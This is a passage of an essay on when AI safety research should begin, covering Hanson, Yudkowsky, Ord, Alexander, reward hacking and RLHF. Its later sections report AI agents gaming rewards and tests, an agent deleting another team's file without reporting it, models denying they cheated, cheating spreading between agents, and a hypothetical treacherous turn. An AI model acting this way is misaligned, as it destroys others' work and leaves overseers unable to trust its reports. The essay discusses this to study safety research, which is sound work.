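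Watching for signs of AGI is a much better plan than waiting twenty years without looking. It works if the signs appear at least L years before AGI, where L is the lead time, and people act on them. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't depend on AGI being centuries away, although in 2019 he thought it was at least one century off.

### How fast progress has to be

Hanson expects a long warning because he thinks progress in AI comes mostly in small steps. He calls progress "lumpy" when a few big breakthroughs account for most of it. In his example, AGI is on average two hundred years away. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, it has a half-percent chance of arriving each year, and Hanson agrees that people had better do something now. If it instead depends on thousands of small advances, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, but it won't arrive next year.

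The average date for AGI is the same in both cases. In the first, a ten-year research programme has about a 5% chance of finishing too late if it starts now and a 9.5% chance if it starts in ten years. In the second, AGI arrives between 180 and 220 years from now, so people could wait 150 years to start the programme with no risk of finishing too late.

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from other fields. Records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 show fairly smooth improvement, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total. Citations to academic papers follow a similar pattern in every field, since the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, was a jump, but considers it no bigger than earlier jumps in computing.

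Hanson spent years debating this with Yudkowsky, who used to write a blog with him. Yudkowsky's early case for urgency was a scenario called "foom", in which a single AI suddenly improves until nobody can stop it. Hanson grants that people have to prepare beforehand if AGI will arrive this way, but he thinks foom is unlikely. He is puzzled that so many people who also reject it still want to start early.

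One answer is that steady progress can be fast. An AI whose abilities double every year improves smoothly, but it might still go from obviously harmless to dangerous in less time than the research takes. Hanson's argument therefore requires progress to be slow as well as smooth, and locomotives are poor evidence of how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that leads to far more capable models. If that is right, a ten-year research programme that starts only when the loop begins will almost certainly finish too late.

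The lead time could also be very long. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, lists reasons for starting early that don't depend on foom. In the comments, Dai says the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people start now. He thinks it would be "pretty hopeless" to wait for a clear ten-year warning before starting. Hanson doubts solving these problems will be much use, and expects people to make progress once they can see the actual systems.

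Hanson's other reply was that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If so, people could shorten the lead time by devoting more resources once the warning came. Others in the discussion objected that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. One of them pointed out that separate teams can help when the answer is a single idea that any of them might have, as with public-key encryption. Whether extra resources could make up for a late start on alignment depends largely on which kind of problem it is, and nobody in the discussion had much evidence either way.

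Dai also questioned whether resources can be saved for later. A donor can invest money and have more to spend later, but a researcher who does something else for ten years doesn't gain extra research time afterward. If skilled people are the main shortage, as many in the field said at the time, a large fund that opens when the warning comes will have trouble finding anyone to hire. The assumption that resources can be saved seems to me the weakest part of Hanson's case.

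### Whether people will agree on the signs

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is a reply to people who want to wait for a signal. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky argues that people in groups hold back because nobody wants to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

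He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be many signs that it is near, but experts will be able to explain each one away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Many researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with their current tools, and by then it will be almost finished.

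Even the people who make a breakthrough may not predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) points out that if Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, he may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Judging him would require a fair sample of his predictions, but people remember the embarrassing ones.

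Katja Grace, who led the surveys of machine-learning researchers, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how people start to act on a danger. Grace (2021) notes that people often ignore real fire alarms, and describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants surrounded by actors stayed put while an alarm rang. She thinks concern normally grows gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. A summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear weapons among the dangers that people took seriously without a single moment of alarm.

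Events since then fit parts of both accounts. Support for safety research among surveyed researchers grew between 2016 and 2023, which is the gradual change Grace describes. But people still disagreed about whether the Hugging Face break-in was an early warning or just bad engineering. Concrete failures did appear before AGI, as Hanson expected, and people argued about what they meant, as Yudkowsky expected. Such arguments leave less time to act for anyone who plans to wait for a warning.

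Yudkowsky suggests distinguishing a plan to wait from procrastination by asking for a schedule. Someone who thinks it is too early should be able to say what people ought to do and how long before AGI they should start. When he was raising money for his institute, he found that people who planned to donate "next year" often said the same thing a year later. Hanson provides part of a schedule by saying what he would track, but he doesn't say what result would make him start.

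### Which work to do first

In his earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks which kinds of work benefit from an early start, rather than giving one answer for all of them. He agrees with much of Hanson's case. He says that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", so someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may find that a different kind mattered, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

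This is a serious argument for waiting. In the invented example above, research has a 90% chance of being in time if it starts now and a 70% chance if it starts in ten years. The later work needs to be only about 1.3 times as useful (0.90 / 0.70) to make up for the delay. Investing the money at 3% a year would increase it by about a third over those ten years, which would be roughly enough by itself if a third more money bought a third more progress. A tenfold gain from knowing what to work on would far outweigh the added risk of being late.

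But Ord describes four reasons for doing some work early:

- **Changing course.** If people are preparing for the wrong danger, they waste less by finding out sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** A researcher who trains early, or an organisation that fixes its problems early, benefits for longer.
- **Growth.** Money in the stock market might double in two or three decades, but Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later.
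- **Work that has to happen in order.** Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be similar. Ord is least sure about this one, and the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on the first three and leave most research on specific dangers until afterwards. Some research would still have to come early, to find out whether a danger was real or to persuade other academics to take it seriously. Hanson would object to the recruiting, since he thinks it is silly to build a field long before anyone needs it. Ord would answer that trained people and money are useful even if the danger differs from the one expected.

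Cotton-Barratt (2015) replies in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that Ord's plan neglects the possibility that AGI comes early. If AGI takes fifty years, many people will have time to work on safety, and one more researcher today will make little difference. If it takes fifteen, only people who are already working can help, and each of them matters more. So preparing for an early AGI can be worthwhile even if a late one is much more likely.

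He compares the value of extra work on AGI arriving within 20 years with extra work on AGI arriving 20 to 70 years away by multiplying three ratios. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, and he used the medians. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. Work on it suffered less from nearsightedness, which made it 1.5 times as relevant. And the late case would receive 10 times as much work in total, so an extra unit of work on the early case would count for 10 times as much:

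0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work aimed at an early AGI therefore came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one. This result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which the five estimates ran from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, work aimed at a late AGI is more than twice as valuable. It is also about one and a half times as valuable in Cotton-Barratt's second model, which assumes that work done today attracts more work in future. He concludes only that both kinds of work are worth doing.

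Others have tried to calculate how quickly donors should spend their money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively recommend that donors spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Donors were spending at most 3% at the time. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is never above 5%, even if AGI is likely to come early, though its author admits that the model is wrong. Under both models, donors spend some money now and invest the rest. Cook and Corlouer also find that in most cases the best schedule is only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest, so a donor who gets the timing slightly wrong doesn't lose much.

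Ord's advice to leave most direct research until later relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for recruiting and changing course ended in 2024, and in *Broad Timelines* his median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now, and doesn't expect that range to narrow much before it happens. Officials who wait for certainty will therefore be left with only the crudest responses. Ord also criticises officials who plan for whichever credible date suits them, comparing them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. He still recommends some slow projects, such as training students and founding new fields, because they could be very valuable if AGI takes longer than expected.

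## Whether useful research can be done before AGI exists

Every calculation about when to start assumes that work done now will be of some use later. Littman and Ng doubted this. In 2015 Scott Alexander and his blog's readers discussed the doubt using the example of computer hacking, a problem nobody has fully solved. If Alan Turing had tried to solve it in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards where German spies couldn't read them. AI risk research from 2015 might look just as silly to the people who eventually build AGI.

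Alexander replied in the essay *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*. He was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build human-level AI, that AI would later become far more capable than humans, and that humanity's survival would then depend on the AI's goals. But he was only about 50% confident in the claims that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore start at once. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a later passage in the essay, where he calls the question of whether basic safety research is possible "silly" because people had already done some.

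The Turing example also slightly understates what researchers could do in 1945. In September of that year, the mathematician Claude Shannon finished a classified report at Bell Labs proving that a cipher is unbreakable, whatever computer the attacker has, if its key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. But this doesn't stop hackers who exploit programming mistakes, which people could hardly study before there were programs.

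### Problems that affect whole classes of minds

Alexander wants people to find problems that affect many kinds of mind and to understand them before engineers need the answers. He says nobody is proposing to write an artificial conscience in 2015 and load it into an AI in 2075.

One of his examples is wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button to stimulate them thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from rewards could have the same flaw, because changing the reward signal directly pays better than doing the work that is supposed to earn it. Alexander remembers hearing about a program that bred pieces of code, keeping whichever scored best. It ended up with code that hacked the scoring function and set the score to an absurdly high number. (He couldn't find the source of this story.)

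Another example comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God even if God almost certainly doesn't exist, because the consequences of being wrong are so great. An AI that multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability can fall for similar arguments. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill 10^15 people, and the AI assigns a one in a trillion chance to his being able to do it. The expected loss is 10^15 / 10^12 = 1,000 deaths, so the AI would let 999 people die to appease him.

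Alexander also describes an "evil genie" problem, in which a machine does what people say instead of what they mean. An AI told to bring peace to the world might kill everyone, since that would end war for good. He accepts that a clever AI may understand what people meant, but its designers still have to give it the goal of doing what they meant.

He gives three reasons for not leaving these problems to later researchers, even though they will know more about AI. One is that some failures may appear only in very capable systems. Animals never evolved a defence against heroin, because until recently none was clever enough to make it. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to cure cancer will look for new medicines as long as people can shut it down, but once they can't, it may find that killing everyone works better. Testing a weaker version would not reveal the problem. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous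 turn".

Another reason is that a fast takeoff, the main argument of his later FAQ, would leave little time for testing. Some problems also take a long time to solve. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years without a general solution, and the survey date of 2040 left them 25 more years.

The treacherous turn is his best reply to Hanson, since engineers can't learn from small failures if there aren't any. But it also means that researchers have to work without experiments, which is hard. Philosophers' failure to solve Pascal's Wager in 345 years may be a reason to start early, or a sign that thinking about such problems in advance makes little progress.

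### Reward hacking

Alexander correctly predicted that machines would learn to hack their rewards, but he was wrong about when. He wrote that dog-level AIs would not learn to do it and that even human-level ones might not be able to. AI agents now do it often, though they are not superintelligent.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the best-known early account in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They thought discussions of superintelligence tended to become too speculative, so they looked for problems that researchers could already run experiments on. They described five, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. For example, it might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new ways to clean.

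Reward hacking happens when an AI scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing the task as intended. In the robot's case, the designer wants a clean office but can't measure cleanliness directly, so the robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows no mess. Cleaning earns the reward, but so does covering the camera, which is easier. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings more reward, so if the robot happens to cover its camera, it will learn to do so more often.

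Amodei and colleagues list several ways reward hacking can happen. A measure that normally goes along with success may stop doing so once a machine tries to maximise it. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. Complicated software has more bugs to exploit. Every score has to be stored or calculated somewhere, so a capable enough agent could tamper with it. In a real case they cite, an evolutionary program searching for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings became more complex.

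Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how common cheating by AI models has become. The security company launched this public record of safety tests in December 2026. It tested 20 models on ordinary tasks and counted the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

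The exact rates are uncertain: Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Neither the uncertainty nor the private sales cast much doubt on a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8%.

Amodei and colleagues wrote their paper a year before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published. Their description of reward hacking still fits, so it was possible to say something true and useful about machines whose design nobody knew yet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used their list to explain what can go wrong with AI. They also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses deliberately left in a system to see whether the agent exploits them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni,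 2026) does much the same thing by building detectable cheats into computing tasks, so that spotting them doesn't depend on a person or another AI.

But describing the problem has not solved it. Amodei and colleagues thought a full solution would be very difficult, and ten years later some leading models still cheat about half the time. There are signs of progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs. Gray Swan's results don't show how much of that improvement, if any, came from research done in the 2010s.

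### Training from human feedback

Human feedback is a better test of whether early research can produce a method that people later use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so somebody has to write a formula for them. That is easy in a video game, which keeps score, but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the program learn the formula from people's choices instead. They cite worries about AI pursuing the wrong goals, including Bostrom's and Russell's, as part of their motivation.

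Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the researchers' software picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and says which clip is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains to get as much predicted reward as possible.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R, and turns the scores into a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

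P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1 point and 95% if A is ahead by 3. Whenever people's choices differ from the predictions, the reward model adjusts its scores. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

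People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as agents that trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which they could recognise but didn't know how to describe with a formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

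In 2000, Ng and Russell published algorithms for a related method, which works out a reward formula by watching somebody do a task. Christiano and colleagues point out that such methods don't work well for behaviour that people can't easily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a body very different from a human's. Ng and Russell weren't writing about AI safety, but Ng had helped with part of the problem fifteen years before he said he didn't know how to work on it productively.

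The 2017 experiments also produced a small case of reward hacking. In some runs, a program that knew the true reward chose between the clips in place of a person. When it gave feedback only at the start of training, the reward model learned just part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they kept up the same rally forever. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

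To use the method on a language model, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a retrospective on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017, before the transformer came out, did not look promising. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first such project in 2019, and human feedback later became a standard part of training chatbots.

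So safety researchers developed a method on Atari games and simulated robots, and companies now use it on systems of a quite different design. This is a good but incomplete answer to Littman's joke about airbags, because Christiano and his colleagues already had agents that learned from rewards, the equivalent of a primitive car. Christiano also thinks the team that built ChatGPT would have developed the method, or something equally good, without him. If he is right, the early research made the method available sooner but wasn't essential to it.

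Human feedback also has an obvious limit as a solution to the control problem. It trains AI to do what people rate highly, and people can't always tell whether something that looks good is good. Christiano saw this as a reason to get the simple version working first, so that researchers could study how it fails and build better methods on it, such as having AI help people judge.

### Whether the early work did harm

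A method that makes AI do what people want also makes the AI easier to sell. A critic commenting on Christiano's post argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to training on human feedback, and that it had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. If AGI is dangerous, safety researchers may have left themselves less time to prepare for it.

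Christiano thinks this greatly exaggerates the effect. He says ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead, because people were surprised by how capable language models had already become. His "wild" guess is that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He is judging his own work, and neither he nor his critic had a good way to measure its effect. But human feedback was always likely to help both safety and sales, so anyone who counts it as a success for early research should also count some of the speedup as a harm.

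### What had to wait for real systems

Alexander's other two problems have had less visible influence. He said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither learning by reward nor formal mathematical decision-making. Developers do train language models with rewards, but the models don't usually choose their words by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, and it is hard to identify anything in a current chatbot that came from work on Pascal's Wager. That work may still matter for some later kind of AI, but nobody can check this yet.

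The evil genie example has held up a little better. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and usually understand what a request means, so a model no longer seems likely to take "bring peace" as an order to kill everyone. But the agent that deleted another team's file did follow its instructions to free up space. As Alexander said, an AI can understand what people want and still not do it.

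Christiano also criticizes much early alignment research for dealing with problems that human feedback already solves and not addressing the important ways in which human feedback fails. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that the most convincing argument against his own work is that most of the follow-up methods didn't work very well with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers had ideas for going beyond simple feedback before they had models good enough to use them.

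Much of today's safety research would have been impossible in 2015. To study whether leading models cheat, the UK government's AI Security Institute had another AI read everything they did and flag any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums, since that AI may miss some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's hacking tests cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

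Other experiments have found things that the 2016 paper gave little reason to expect. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as something a single agent does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents also learn it from each other. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheater cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These findings matter to any company that relies on catching and rejecting bad work, and researchers could not have made them without capable agents to test.

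Hanson would expect research on real systems to teach people more, and Christiano largely agrees. Christiano thinks the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. He still defends starting earlier, because researchers need practice at turning ideas into working methods and because the difficult problems are hard to work on until somebody has dealt with the basic ones. His own experience suggests leaving plenty of time for this. His 2017 plans to apply human feedback to language models, and then build a more advanced method on top, took about two and a half times as long as he expected.
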